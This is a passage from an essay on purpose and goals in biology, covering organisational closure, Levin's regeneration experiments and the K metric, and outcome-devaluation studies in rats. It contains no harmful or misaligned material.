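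Such conflicts rarely disrupt the organism as a whole, because most of its other genes lose from them. A gene on another chromosome still reaches only half of the carrier's offspring, so it suffers the loss of fertility without being passed on more often. Selection therefore favours variants of these other genes that suppress the distorter. Levin and Grafen use the phrase "parliament of the genes" for this tendency of the majority to suppress genes that gain at their expense.

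Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, and that if every trait had to have evolved for the organism's fitness, few organisms would qualify as agents. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing parts, which these plants inherit through the egg) stop the plant making pollen. Okasha says that this male sterility can be a goal of those genes but not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say instead that the plant tolerates its mitochondria's behaviour. Wilson is right that there is no sharp line, and Okasha himself requires only approximate unity. But saying that the plant tolerates being sterile explains little, because if we can describe any harmful trait this way, calling the organism an agent no longer helps us predict which traits it will have.

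### What animals want

Even a perfectly unified organism need not be trying to maximise its fitness. In the 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps, rather like a very large female. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a supernormal stimulus. A male on a bottle wastes time he could use to find a mate, but he is responding to the features that led his ancestors to females.

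The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation executers rather than fitness maximisers. An adaptation executer uses mechanisms that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they help now. A fitness maximiser would change its behaviour whenever doing so was likely to leave it more descendants. The two behave alike in conditions like those in which the mechanisms evolved, so we can often predict an animal's behaviour by asking what would maximise its fitness. A male jewel beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle is executing an adaptation, since a fitness maximiser would leave the bottle and look for a female.

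Selection could hardly have built the beetle to pursue fitness directly, because a feedback loop requires a measurable quantity and no beetle can measure how many grandchildren an action will bring. It can detect colour, shine and texture, which used to be reliable signs of a female. Selection for reproduction likewise produced animals that want food, sex and safety, and those wants can continue when they no longer lead to offspring. The human taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors find ripe fruit and other sources of energy. Today it also leads people to buy artificially sweetened drinks that provide almost no energy.

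Function and goal can also differ in animals that seem to have no desires. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down through the water each day. Larry Wright took their goal to be keeping the light around them constant, since experimenters can shift them with artificial lamps. But plankton probably gain nothing from constant light itself, and Okasha thinks the function of the movement is more likely something that accompanies constant light, such as avoiding predators.

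People sometimes recognise that their own goals differ from the functions their desires were selected for, and act accordingly. A couple who use contraception know that sex can lead to children and take steps to prevent it. If the selected function of sexual desire is reproduction, their desire does not fulfil that function when the contraception works. But the couple have not failed at anything they were trying to do, since they wanted to have sex without conceiving and would have failed if they had conceived.

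## Can a system get purposes of its own by keeping itself in existence?

According to the organisational account, a living thing has purposes because its own activity keeps it in existence, and its parts are for whatever they contribute to this. The parts of a newly built cell would therefore have functions from the start. On a selectionist theory, they would not have functions yet, because the cell would have no ancestors. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* notes that supporters of the organisational account often trace the idea to Kant's concept of a natural purpose.

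In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that natural selection can't be the most basic source of purpose, because it presupposes organisms that can already survive and reproduce. Even if they are right, this shows only that self-maintenance came before selection, not that it is purposive. They also consider feedback too weak a basis for biological purpose. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady but doesn't make its own metal strip, whereas an organism builds and replaces the parts of its feedback loops.

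### From autopoiesis to closure

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that a living thing is a network of processes that produces the components needed to carry out those processes. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* explains that the word replaced their earlier phrase "circular organization".

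*Autopoiesis*, a 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, illustrated the idea with a computer model. Particles moved about on a grid, and a catalyst turned pairs of them into links, which could join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Fresh particles could pass through the chain, but the catalyst and loose links could not. Links occasionally decayed, leaving gaps that new links from inside could fill. By keeping the catalyst and loose links inside, the chain sustained the production of links that repaired it.

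Maturana and Varela denied that self-maintaining systems have goals. They objected to biologists who located an organism's purpose in its genes alone, and they thought that evolutionary history could not explain how an individual works now. Mossio and Bich reply that these objections count against two accounts of purpose but not against purpose itself. Varela later changed his mind, and his 2002 paper with Andreas Weber gave a teleological reading of autopoiesis. The philosopher Nathaniel Barrett credits the paper with starting a "normative turn" among Varela's followers.

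Non-living systems can also form circles of production, however. Seas produce clouds, clouds produce rain, and rain feeds the rivers that refill the seas. Montévil and Mossio (2015) object in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that the theory of autopoiesis never made clear how a cell differs from such a cycle.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen suggested an answer that separates the material a process uses up from whatever directs the process and survives it. When an enzyme breaks down a sugar, the sugar is the material and the enzyme directs the change. Rosen claimed that an organism produces everything within it that plays the enzyme's role. Stuart Kauffman, another theoretical biologist, connected this with energy. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, explain his idea with a cannon. Exploding gunpowder launches the ball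 only because the barrel channels its energy, and making the barrel took work. People do that work for a cannon, but a cell itself builds the structures that channel its energy.

### A small cycle in a cell

Montévil and Mossio call something that plays the barrel's role a constraint. Suppose that A turns into B. Over a given timescale, C is a constraint on this process if

(1) A turns into B differently under the influence of C, and

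(2) the features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. Without them, oxygen would only diffuse through the body, and they keep their shape while they carry it to the cells. Enzymes also meet both conditions. An enzyme can speed up a reaction that would otherwise take centuries, and although it binds to other molecules along the way, it finishes the reaction in its original state. The timescale matters because no constraint lasts forever. Over longer periods, blood vessels grow and enzymes fall apart.

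A constraint is supposed to channel energy without supplying any. Montévil and Mossio argue that the heart's architecture is a constraint, because it directs energy into the blood and is still intact after the beat. Although the heart gives energy to the blood, they trace that energy to chemicals that the heart muscle uses up.

One constraint depends on a second if the second acts on a process that makes or repairs the first. A set of constraints has closure if each constraint depends directly on another in the set and helps to produce another in the set, and if the set can't be split into two closed sets. The table shows a much simplified example from a cell.

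| Constraint | What it does | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the enzymes, ribosomes and raw materials together | Enzymes that make membrane material |
| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that make membrane material and parts of ribosomes | Ribosomes, using raw materials that the membrane holds in |
| Ribosomes | Assemble the enzymes | Enzymes that make their parts |

If the enzymes stopped making membrane material, the membrane would eventually leak. The raw materials would escape, and without them the ribosomes could make no more enzymes. Each constraint therefore depends on the others to persist. The constraints form a closed loop, but the cell is still open to matter and energy because it needs food from outside.

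Closure always combines slow and fast processes. A slow process can renew a constraint that acts quickly, but not every step can work this way, because the loop leads back to where it started. Somewhere a fast process has to sustain a slower one. In bone, for example, cells can make a certain enzyme faster than that enzyme can help lay down mineral.

The water cycle does not have closure. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so they are the material of the cycle and not constraints on it. The slope of the land directs the river, but the cycle didn't produce the slope. Rivers do carve their own beds, but Mossio and Bich reply that water would keep circulating even if they didn't.

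### From closure to purpose

Mossio and Bich argue that closure makes a system purposive because the system's own activity helps to determine whether it exists. A cell contains enzymes partly because of what enzymes do, since without them it would lose its membrane and could not make more enzymes. Wright identified this pattern, in which a thing is there because of its effects. Here, though, it holds within the life of a single cell, because the enzymes working now make later ones possible.

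The same is true of the cell as a whole, so Mossio and Bich identify its goal with the conditions it needs to exist. This goal also gives the cell a standard for its behaviour, because the cell must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. A part's function is what it contributes, as a constraint, to keeping the cell going. A knife doesn't maintain itself, so any standard for it has to come from the people who make or use it.

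On this account, Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, and the eyes of a fish that lives in darkness have none unless they still do something for the fish. The account also improves on the physical measure of viability. The scientist had to choose that measure, but here the system's own organisation determines what it needs to maintain. Someone still has to decide which constraints to include, however. Montévil and Mossio admit that nobody has a complete list of constraints for any organism, and they recommend ascribing closure only to the largest closed set in the available description.

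Malfunction is harder to explain. A stopped heart contributes nothing to keeping the body in existence, so the account, like goal theories of function, has trouble explaining why the heart still has a function that it fails to perform. A defender can reply that the body's other organs still need blood, and that their need sets the standard for the heart. This works well for a feeble heart in a living patient. Once the patient has died, no organisation remains to need anything, and the defender can say only that the heart *did* fail, though that may be enough.

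### Doing better and worse

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone could not explain how a living thing can be well or ill, because existence is all or nothing. Two cells, for example, might each have 50 units of energy, lose 5 an hour, and die if they drop below 20. One carries on as before and reaches the limit in six hours. The other responds to the loss by slowing its growth, which halves the rate of loss and gives it twelve hours to find food. Both cells are producing themselves for the first six hours, so autopoiesis doesn't explain why the first is doing worse.

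The second cell has what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether its state is approaching or moving away from the limit of what it can survive, and its response turns it back before it reaches that limit. A falling energy store can therefore be bad for the cell without being fatal. Mossio's co-author Bich has since moved in a similar direction. In *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024), he calls the notion of closure too narrow because it focuses on self-production. He proposes to ground purpose in a living system's ability to maintain itself by controlling its internal processes and behaviour.

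In 2009 Di Paolo, Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of a minimal agent. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, list its three conditions as individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system's own activity marks it off from its surroundings. A thermostat lacks it, because an observer could just as well count the heater, or the whole room, as part of the system. Interactional asymmetry means that the system itself adjusts its relation to the environment. A bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar, but not when a current carries it there. Normativity means that the adjustment can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. A muscle spasm starts within a person but doesn't succeed or fail at anything.

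When the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards a chemical that it can hardly use as food, it wastes energy it needs to stay alive, so it fails by its own standard. That verdict seems right, and we can reach it without appealing to the bacterium's history. But we still need natural selection to explain why the bacterium's receptors usually guide it to something useful.

### The candle flame

The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom Mossio and Bich quote, points out that a candle flame maintains itself too. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax for fuel, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. If helping to maintain the conditions for one's own existence is enough to have a purpose, then a flame seems to have one, and seems to fail at it when someone blows it out.

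Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist, replies that flames and whirlpools are entirely products of the conditions around them. According to Nahas and Sachs, he thinks these systems lack a unified structure that helps to maintain itself. Yet as Bickhard describes it, a flame seems to do just that. Mossio and Bich report that researchers disagree about whether such systems produce any of their own constraints. Mossio and Bich themselves have argued elsewhere that such systems do, and they accept that a flame would then have a minimal purpose of its own. They stress that it would still differ greatly from a cell. A flame produces at most one constraint, the flame itself, so it has no mutually dependent parts and none of its parts has a function.

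This is a serious concession. The contrast between one constraint and several explains why cells have parts with functions, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks a flame has no purpose at all. Garson adds that even closure may apply to many simple things that nobody considers alive. Mossio and Bich reply that they know of no clear non-living case outside theoretical and computer models, and that any real one would probably be complex enough to count as nearly alive. They also point out that selectionists have a similar problem with Bedau's crystals.

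Appealing to adaptivity is a more convincing reply to the flame example. As the wax runs out, the flame does nothing to make it last. Bickhard himself draws a similar distinction between a bacterium, which can change how it swims when conditions get worse, and a flame, which has only one way of keeping itself going. But this reply requires giving up the claim that self-maintenance is enough for purpose. Self-maintenance can still supply the standard, but the system must also regulate itself by it.

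### How self-maintenance could begin

Deacon's autogen is a model of what could have come between flames and cells, if cells have purposes and flames don't. In the model, two simple chemical processes keep each other going. In one, molecules catalyse one another's production. In the other, molecules assemble into a shell, as the proteins that coat some viruses do.

Without the other, each process would soon stop. The catalysts would drift apart, and the shells would stop growing once they had used up the loose shell molecules. Deacon joins the two by supposing that the catalytic reactions also produce shell molecules. Shell molecules are then most plentiful near the catalysts, so shells tend to form around the catalysts and keep them from drifting away.

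A sealed autogen is inert and uses no energy. If it breaks open where raw materials are available, the catalysts become active again and produce shell molecules that can re-enclose them. If some of the catalysts end up in a second shell, the autogen has reproduced. Deacon compares it to a virus that isn't a parasite. Unlike a flame, which leaves nothing behind that could relight it when it goes out, a broken autogen can rebuild itself.

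Deacon offers the autogen as a kind of proof of concept, so it shows only one way self-maintenance could have begun. The autogen also repairs itself only after it breaks, which is at most a rudimentary form of adaptivity.

He also claims that an autogen can interpret its surroundings. In one version of the model, raw materials that stick to the shell weaken it, so it tends to open where it can rebuild. "Interpret" is a strong word for this, but the autogen's response can be wrong, since a shell that opened where it could not rebuild would lose its catalysts.

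### Reproduction and self-sacrifice

Pacific salmon stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and then die. If a salmon's only goal were to stay in existence, spawning would be a failure and its ovaries would have no function. In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno replied that parent and offspring belong to one organisation that extends over time. The ovaries help to maintain this larger organisation, so they have a function even though the individual dies.

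The reply gives the right answer about ovaries, but it brings the organisational account closer to selectionist theories, which Mossio and Bich criticised partly for treating the lineage, rather than the individual organism, as the system with purposes. The two accounts still differ, because on the organisational account ovaries could have this function in the first salmon that ever spawned, before selection had favoured them.

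A honeybee that dies defending her hive may be helping to maintain her colony. Mossio and Bich do not object in principle to attributing closure to systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems. But Montévil and Mossio do not want to attribute it to every group whose members depend on one another. They imagine people who divide the work of hunting and cooking, and suggest that the group lacks closure because other processes come between the hunt and the maintenance of anyone's body. A bee colony might lack closure for the same reason, since nectar passes through several bees before it feeds the young, and in that case the sting would serve neither the bee nor any larger system with closure.

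The sacrifices people make can be harder still to explain. Yin and Wu give the example of someone who goes hungry to keep a promise. They accept that social norms can conflict with immediate biological advantage, and treat these norms as a separate level of normativity. Some of Varela's followers add that habits and ways of life also sustain themselves, and so have their own standards. This may be true, but someone who keeps a promise to a friend is usually trying to help the friend, not to preserve a habit of keeping promises.

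### Does a cell have a stake in its survival?

Critics can say that Mossio and Bich have described what a cell needs in order to persist without showing that it has any stake in persisting. A cell must take in food or it will cease to exist, but an ice cube must also stay cold or it will melt, and nobody concludes that the ice cube ought to stay cold.

Defenders often answer with an idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas. An ice cube in a freezer lasts without doing anything, whereas an organism must keep renewing itself or die. This difference helps explain why we can call a cell's death a failure without referring to anyone else's wishes. But having a stake can also mean that the outcome matters to the one who has it. The argument doesn't show that survival matters to a cell in this sense, any more than pumping matters to a heart.

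Barrett raises another problem, this one for enactivists, the followers of Varela who explain the mind as growing out of the activity of living bodies. When they define their norms explicitly, he says, the norms are purely negative, ruling out whatever would destroy the organism but not favouring one safe option over another. Adaptivity helps a little, because it makes some survivable states worse than others. But a well-fed kitten chasing a ball of wool can succeed or fail at catching it, even though she isn't escaping any danger.

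The question also matters in ethics, because biocentrists believe that every living thing has a good of its own. *Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm, 2017) examines whether organisational purposes could support their view. If self-maintenance were enough to give a thing a good of its own, it would be hard to deny that the candle flame has one too.

### Acting ahead of time

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that a system can maintain itself, and even have goals, without being an agent. They call a system autonomous if it renews its own constraints, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. In their view, an agent must also anticipate, by adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings in response to what may happen. They think earlier definitions of agency, including that of Barandiaran and his colleagues, are too permissive because they come close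 to equating agency with adaptive self-stabilisation.

The cell that slows its growth when its energy store is falling is goal-directed in this sense. To be an agent, it would also have to prepare for shortages before they begin, perhaps by responding to a chemical that usually precedes them. To do that, it would need to already contain something that links the chemical to the shortage.

The line between goal-directedness and agency is less sharp than these definitions suggest. López-Díaz and Gershenson also claim that closure produces a primitive kind of anticipation once its processes run on different timescales. Any cell with full closure would then already be close to agency, and their distinction would separate cells from flames better than it separates some cells from others. But they don't treat agency as all or nothing, and they propose measurements that could support or refute the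 claim that a particular system has it.

It is also unclear whether anticipation should be credited to the individual organism or to its lineage. In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets the sugar lactose before it meets another sugar, maltose, and lactose partly switches on the genes for using maltose, so the bacterium prepares for maltose before encountering it. But when researchers grew *E. coli* for hundreds of generations with lactose and no maltose afterwards, the lineage evolved a weaker response, without any individual bacterium needing to learn that maltose would not follow.

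## Do cells and tissues pursue goals?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, believes that the cells and tissues inside an organism have goals of their own. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for this in a 2020 essay, *Cognition All the Way Down*. They wrote that engineers have had a practical science of purposeful machines since the 1940s and suggested that "biologists catch up", a passage quoted by Bourrat and Barron (2026) in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*.

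It isn't always clear how literally Levin means this. Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a thing whenever doing so helps us predict it, but Bourrat and Barron think the essay's rhetoric sometimes suggests a stronger claim. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) attribute agency to every level of the body in the cybernetic sense of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's 1943 paper. On that reading, the claim is roughly that bodies contain feedback loops at every level, which few biologists would deny. It is more surprising when cells correct the shape of a whole face or head, because no single cell has a face or head to measure.

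### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, disabled a protein that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes in developing African clawed frogs. This altered the voltage across the membranes, and the tadpoles developed misshapen or misplaced facial parts. Some of the defects, including ones in the jaws, corrected themselves over the following months, before the tadpoles turned into frogs.

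If development moved each part a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a part that began in the wrong place would finish in the wrong place. The correction, an example of plasticity, must therefore depend on the part's position or shape.

Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tried four other treatments on embryos: ethanol, the drugs thioridazine and ICI 118,551, and an injected molecule that hinders cartilage growth. More than 60 per cent of the tadpoles treated with thioridazine had severely malformed facial cartilage at first, but 13 per cent did a few developmental stages later. With ethanol, the figure fell from 24 to 12 per cent. About 80 per cent of the injected tadpoles had some noticeable malformation at first, and 43 per cent did later.

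Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles treated with thioridazine, and most of those with misshapen eyes came to match untreated tadpoles, though sometimes only one eye improved. Following individuals matters because the percentages come from different animals at each stage, and the worst cases could have died between stages.

The drug ICI 118,551 left 90 to 98 per cent of tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues took this to suggest that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but can't make missing pieces from scratch. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin then found that defects caused by another drug, ivermectin, persisted or got worse (*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, 2025). The tadpoles' jaws started out too narrow and became narrower, and their eyes started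 out with a normal shape but became abnormal.

These failures are compatible with Levin's view, because a system can have a goal without the means to reach it. He could also say that ivermectin changed the target, so that the tadpoles were heading for a narrow jaw. But if any face, normal or abnormal, counts as evidence of a matching target, no result could count against the idea. Testing it requires identifying the target before the tissue reaches it.

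### Flatworms with two heads

If someone cuts off a planarian flatworm's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. The worm's cells exchange ions through channels called gap junctions. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016), briefly blocking these channels with a drug in the species *Dugesia japonica* can produce a worm with a head at each end. If experimenters cut such a worm in plain water, long after the drug has left its tissues, the pieces again grow two heads.

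Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a more revealing experiment, in which researchers treated worms with an ionophore, a chemical that carries ions across membranes. The worms still had one head, and the genes typical of heads were active only at the front, but a voltage-sensitive dye showed that their electrical pattern had changed. When the researchers cut these worms, the pieces grew into two-headed animals. Since the electrical pattern changed before the anatomy did, an observer might use it to predict what a worm would grow after an injury.

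Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) describes the body's target shape as a set point that experience can rewrite. In one of its examples, a wound to a deer's antler can make an extra branch grow in the same place in later years, after the deer has shed the wounded antler. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), experimenters beheaded flatworms of the species *Girardia dorotocephala* and briefly blocked their gap junctions. Some grew heads shaped like those of other species, although their genomes had not changed.

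The second head has a simpler explanation, however. Each wound may respond only to a local signal that determines whether it grows a head or a tail. If the signal favours a head at both ends, the worm will grow two heads without storing a plan of a two-headed worm. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves report that interfering with β-catenin, a protein that helps to distinguish the head end from the tail end, also produces two-headed worms. The persistence of the change does not prove that the worm stores a plan either, because a light switch also stays in position without storing one.

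A local signal doesn't explain all of regeneration. A planarian fragment replaces what is missing, rescales its remaining tissue, and stops when it has the proportions of a whole worm. To do this, its cells must in some way respond to the difference between the present shape and the finished one. The worm's overall proportions are therefore better evidence for a target than its second head is, although the second head is the more famous result.

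### How much better than chance?

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose measuring biological intelligence by how efficiently a system searches for a solution. They describe a problem by listing the states a system could be in, the moves it could make, the moves that are impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the system with a searcher that moves at random:

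K = log₁₀(cost of random search / observed cost)

If K is 0, the system does no better than chance, and each additional point means a further tenfold saving. The saving could be in energy, but in both examples it is in time.

One example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards the source of a chemical signal, covering 100 micrometres in about 100 seconds. A cell wandering at random would take roughly the square of the distance divided by its rate of spread, which is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster than a randomly wandering cell, and K is about 2.2. Another common formula halves the random time and lowers K to about 1.9. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, because researchers have measured how amoebae wander.

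The flatworm example is much less secure. Barium chloride, which disrupts the electrical signals that regeneration needs, destroyed the front ends of about 83 per cent of *Dugesia japonica* worms within three days. By day 37 the worms had grown normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The levels of about 2,700 gene transcripts differed between the new heads and ordinary ones. Flatworms did not typically encounter barium during their evolution, so they are unlikely to have a ready-made response to it.

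Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, which makes K about 21.

Nobody has measured the number ten, though. The same calculation with other numbers gives very different results:

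| Genes that must change | Possible combinations | Time to try them all | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider ten a conservative guess. But they also calculate as if only one combination worked and a cell gained nothing by getting nine of the ten genes right. If each correct change helped a little and the cells could keep the changes that helped, they could find the ten one at a time. The 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 single changes in one 30-hour cycle, so ten cycles would take less than two weeks, which is faster than the worms.

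The paper acknowledges that "K is only as good as the null model" (the random baseline), and argues that using K at least forces researchers to state their assumptions. That is an advantage, but the figure of 21 is still more the result of an assumption about flatworms than a measurement of them.

A high K also doesn't show that a thing has a goal. A grain of sand a millimetre across sinks through a metre of still water in about ten seconds. The formula for the amoeba's random walk implies that the grain would take about 70 million years to cover the same distance if only the jostling of water molecules moved it. The grain's K is therefore about 14, far higher than the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition requires a system to have objectives of its own, so they could reply that reaching the bottom isn't a goal for the grain. But then we have to know whether something has a goal before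 we can calculate its K.

### Moving the parts around

Bourrat and Barron propose a test that doesn't depend on how clever a system's behaviour is. They imagine moving an entity to a random place elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for some time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only when returned to a particular position in a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system. They call the test crude, and it identifies only candidates because they want to avoid the dispute over whether having a goal requires representing it.

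Whether something is a candidate depends on its surroundings. A single human gene fails the test because cells copy DNA from special starting points, which a single gene generally lacks, so a gene that landed at random in the nucleus would not normally get copied. Outside the nucleus, nothing would repair it and the cell might destroy it as foreign. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places in the genome. Some carry the instructions for all the proteins they need for this, and these pass the test within a cell. Others need proteins made by their relatives, so they pass only if those relatives are present.

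Single-celled organisms easily pass the test of surviving a move. Many cells from animal bodies also survive for a while, and some reproduce, but a long motor neuron would soon die. Organs mostly fail, since a transplanted organ dies unless a surgeon reconnects its blood supply. A whole honeybee colony passes, since it survives when a beekeeper moves the hive. Laboratory-grown miniature organs can live outside a body, but only under precise conditions, and they would die if left on a laboratory bench.

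If the test is right, Levin's view is easier to defend for cells than for tissues. A tadpole's jaw could not live apart from the tadpole, so the goal of having a normal face would belong to the tadpole. The evidence about mechanisms also supports this. Pinet and colleagues suspect that the hormone prolactin helps trigger the correction, and Jones and colleagues suggest that nerves may be involved. A planarian fragment is different because it can grow into a whole worm almost anywhere in its pond.

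The test is better at showing which things have survival as a goal than which have any goal at all. A worker honeybee seems to fail it because she can't found a colony and soon dies if isolated, yet she flies to flowers and back as purposefully as almost any insect. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, and for those the hive may well be the right unit. But something can pursue a narrower goal without being able to maintain itself, as a homing torpedo does.

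### When goal language helps

Bourrat and Barron treat the usefulness of explaining something by a goal as separate from whether it has one, because such explanations can help even when the thing has no goal. They distinguish algorithmic explanations, which go through a mechanism step by step, from teleonomic ones, which mention a purpose. Either kind can be applied to things with or without goals, which gives four combinations.

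| | Explained by mechanism | Explained by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for having goals | How a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
| Not a candidate | How a biochemical pathway works | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |

A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book covering fluid flow, muscle and nerves, but it is often enough to know that the heart is for pumping blood. Assuming that a structure has a particular purpose also suggests hypotheses, because we can work out what else should be true of the structure and check.

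But the short explanation leaves out details that may matter. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring. They missed a more complicated situation, in which the workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s, people who claimed that animals behave for the good of their species similarly ignored how selection affects individuals. Bourrat and Barron also warn that people may forget that a goal was only a convenient description and start to treat it as a fact.

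In the tadpole experiments, the idea that a face has a target shape gives researchers a reason to look for whatever detects deviations from it. But that idea alone would have led researchers to expect the tissue to correct the damage from ivermectin too. Jones and colleagues had to look at mechanisms to explain the difference, and they found that certain genes for remodelling tissue were more active only in the tadpoles that recovered.

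### What does regeneration add to error correction?

In their 2025 paper *Biological agency: A concept without a research program*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticise the wider movement that treats organisms as agents in a sense that mechanisms and natural selection supposedly can't explain. Their main objection is that there is no evidence that this idea advances experimental research. They also argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better.

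Levin accepts the standard behind this criticism. He and Chis-Ciure argue in their paper that words like "memory" are legitimate only if they lead to new discoveries. He can point to the flatworms, where the search for a stored target shape has produced results that few biologists would have expected. But a biologist who had never called a tissue an agent could have looked for a set point and run the same experiments. The discoveries support the idea that anatomy has a set point, but it's less clear that they support anything more.

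A regenerating flatworm has a goal in the modest sense that a thermostat does, because it has a set point, and Levin is right that this involves no mysticism. The experiments show that bodies resist damage, but they also suggest that a body's target can change while its genes and visible anatomy stay the same, much as someone can turn a thermostat's dial without touching the heater. If the altered target is the only standard, however, a worm that grows two heads has succeeded. Calling the second head a mistake requires another standard, such as the worm's ancestry or survival.

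Chis-Ciure and Levin go further and call the altered voltage pattern in the one-headed worms a representation, because it corresponds to a body that the worms don't yet have. But a representation has to be capable of being wrong, and it is hard to see what this one could be wrong about. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold room doesn't misrepresent the room's temperature. The voltage pattern may likewise determine what the worm will grow without describing anything.

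The barium experiment is the best evidence for something beyond error correction, because the worms reached a working head, their usual outcome, by an unfamiliar route. It would be even stronger evidence if the cells had selected the changes because of what they would lead to. But the cells may have tried changes and kept the ones that helped, or used a general response to disturbed ion levels that evolved for other reasons. The gene measurements come from heads that had already adapted, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. Sampling the worms repeatedly during the 37 days might, since a trial-and-error search should produce many changes that later disappear, while a ready-made response should look much the same in every worm from the start.

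## When does an animal act for the sake of an outcome it represents?

The woman walks to the shop because she wants milk and believes that walking there will get it. She would stay at home if she heard that the shop had run out, or if milk had begun to make her ill. Psychologists look for the same pattern in animals. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, call an action goal-directed when the animal knows that the action produces a certain outcome and uses its current evaluation of that outcome to decide whether to act. This sense of "goal-directed" is much narrower than the one that covers thermostats and regenerating flatworms.

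A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to meet both conditions, but it might press only because food followed earlier presses and strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Psychologists call such a response a habit. A habit requires no expectation of food, yet while the lever keeps delivering food that the rat likes, a rat pressing out of habit behaves just like one that presses in order to eat.

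### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two possibilities with a method now known as outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. After a food had been paired with illness several times, the rats ate less of it. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

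In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not have learnt from pressing that the lever now produced food they disliked. Illness in general doesn't explain the difference, because the control rats also had an aversion, which later tests confirmed was about as strong.

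If the rats had learnt only a link between the lever and pressing it, both groups would have pressed equally, because that link doesn't include which food follows. The rats must have learnt separately that pressing brings a certain food and that this food is now unpleasant, and then combined the two.

The experiment also meets the requirement that a representation can be wrong. During the test the lever delivers nothing, so a control rat that presses for food it still likes has a false expectation. Nothing comparable could make the altered voltage pattern in the one-headed flatworms false. We still can't say whether the rat expects a sweet taste, a meal or something else, and the frog raises the same problem. But the rat isn't pressing for just any food, because a hungry rat with an aversion to the pellets presses less.

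The rat need not think about causes as a person does. Perhaps the idea of pressing evokes the idea of the pellet, which inhibits the press if the pellet is unpleasant. Adams and Dickinson discussed their results in modest terms, asking whether the food forms part of the associations that rats acquire in training. Even on this associative account, something in the rat represents food that isn't there and affects what the rat does.

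### Learning what to want

In later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson paired sucrose with illness only once. The rats kept pressing the lever for sucrose as before, unless they had tasted it again between the illness and the test. Rats seem to need to taste the sucrose and find it unpleasant before they stop working for it. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

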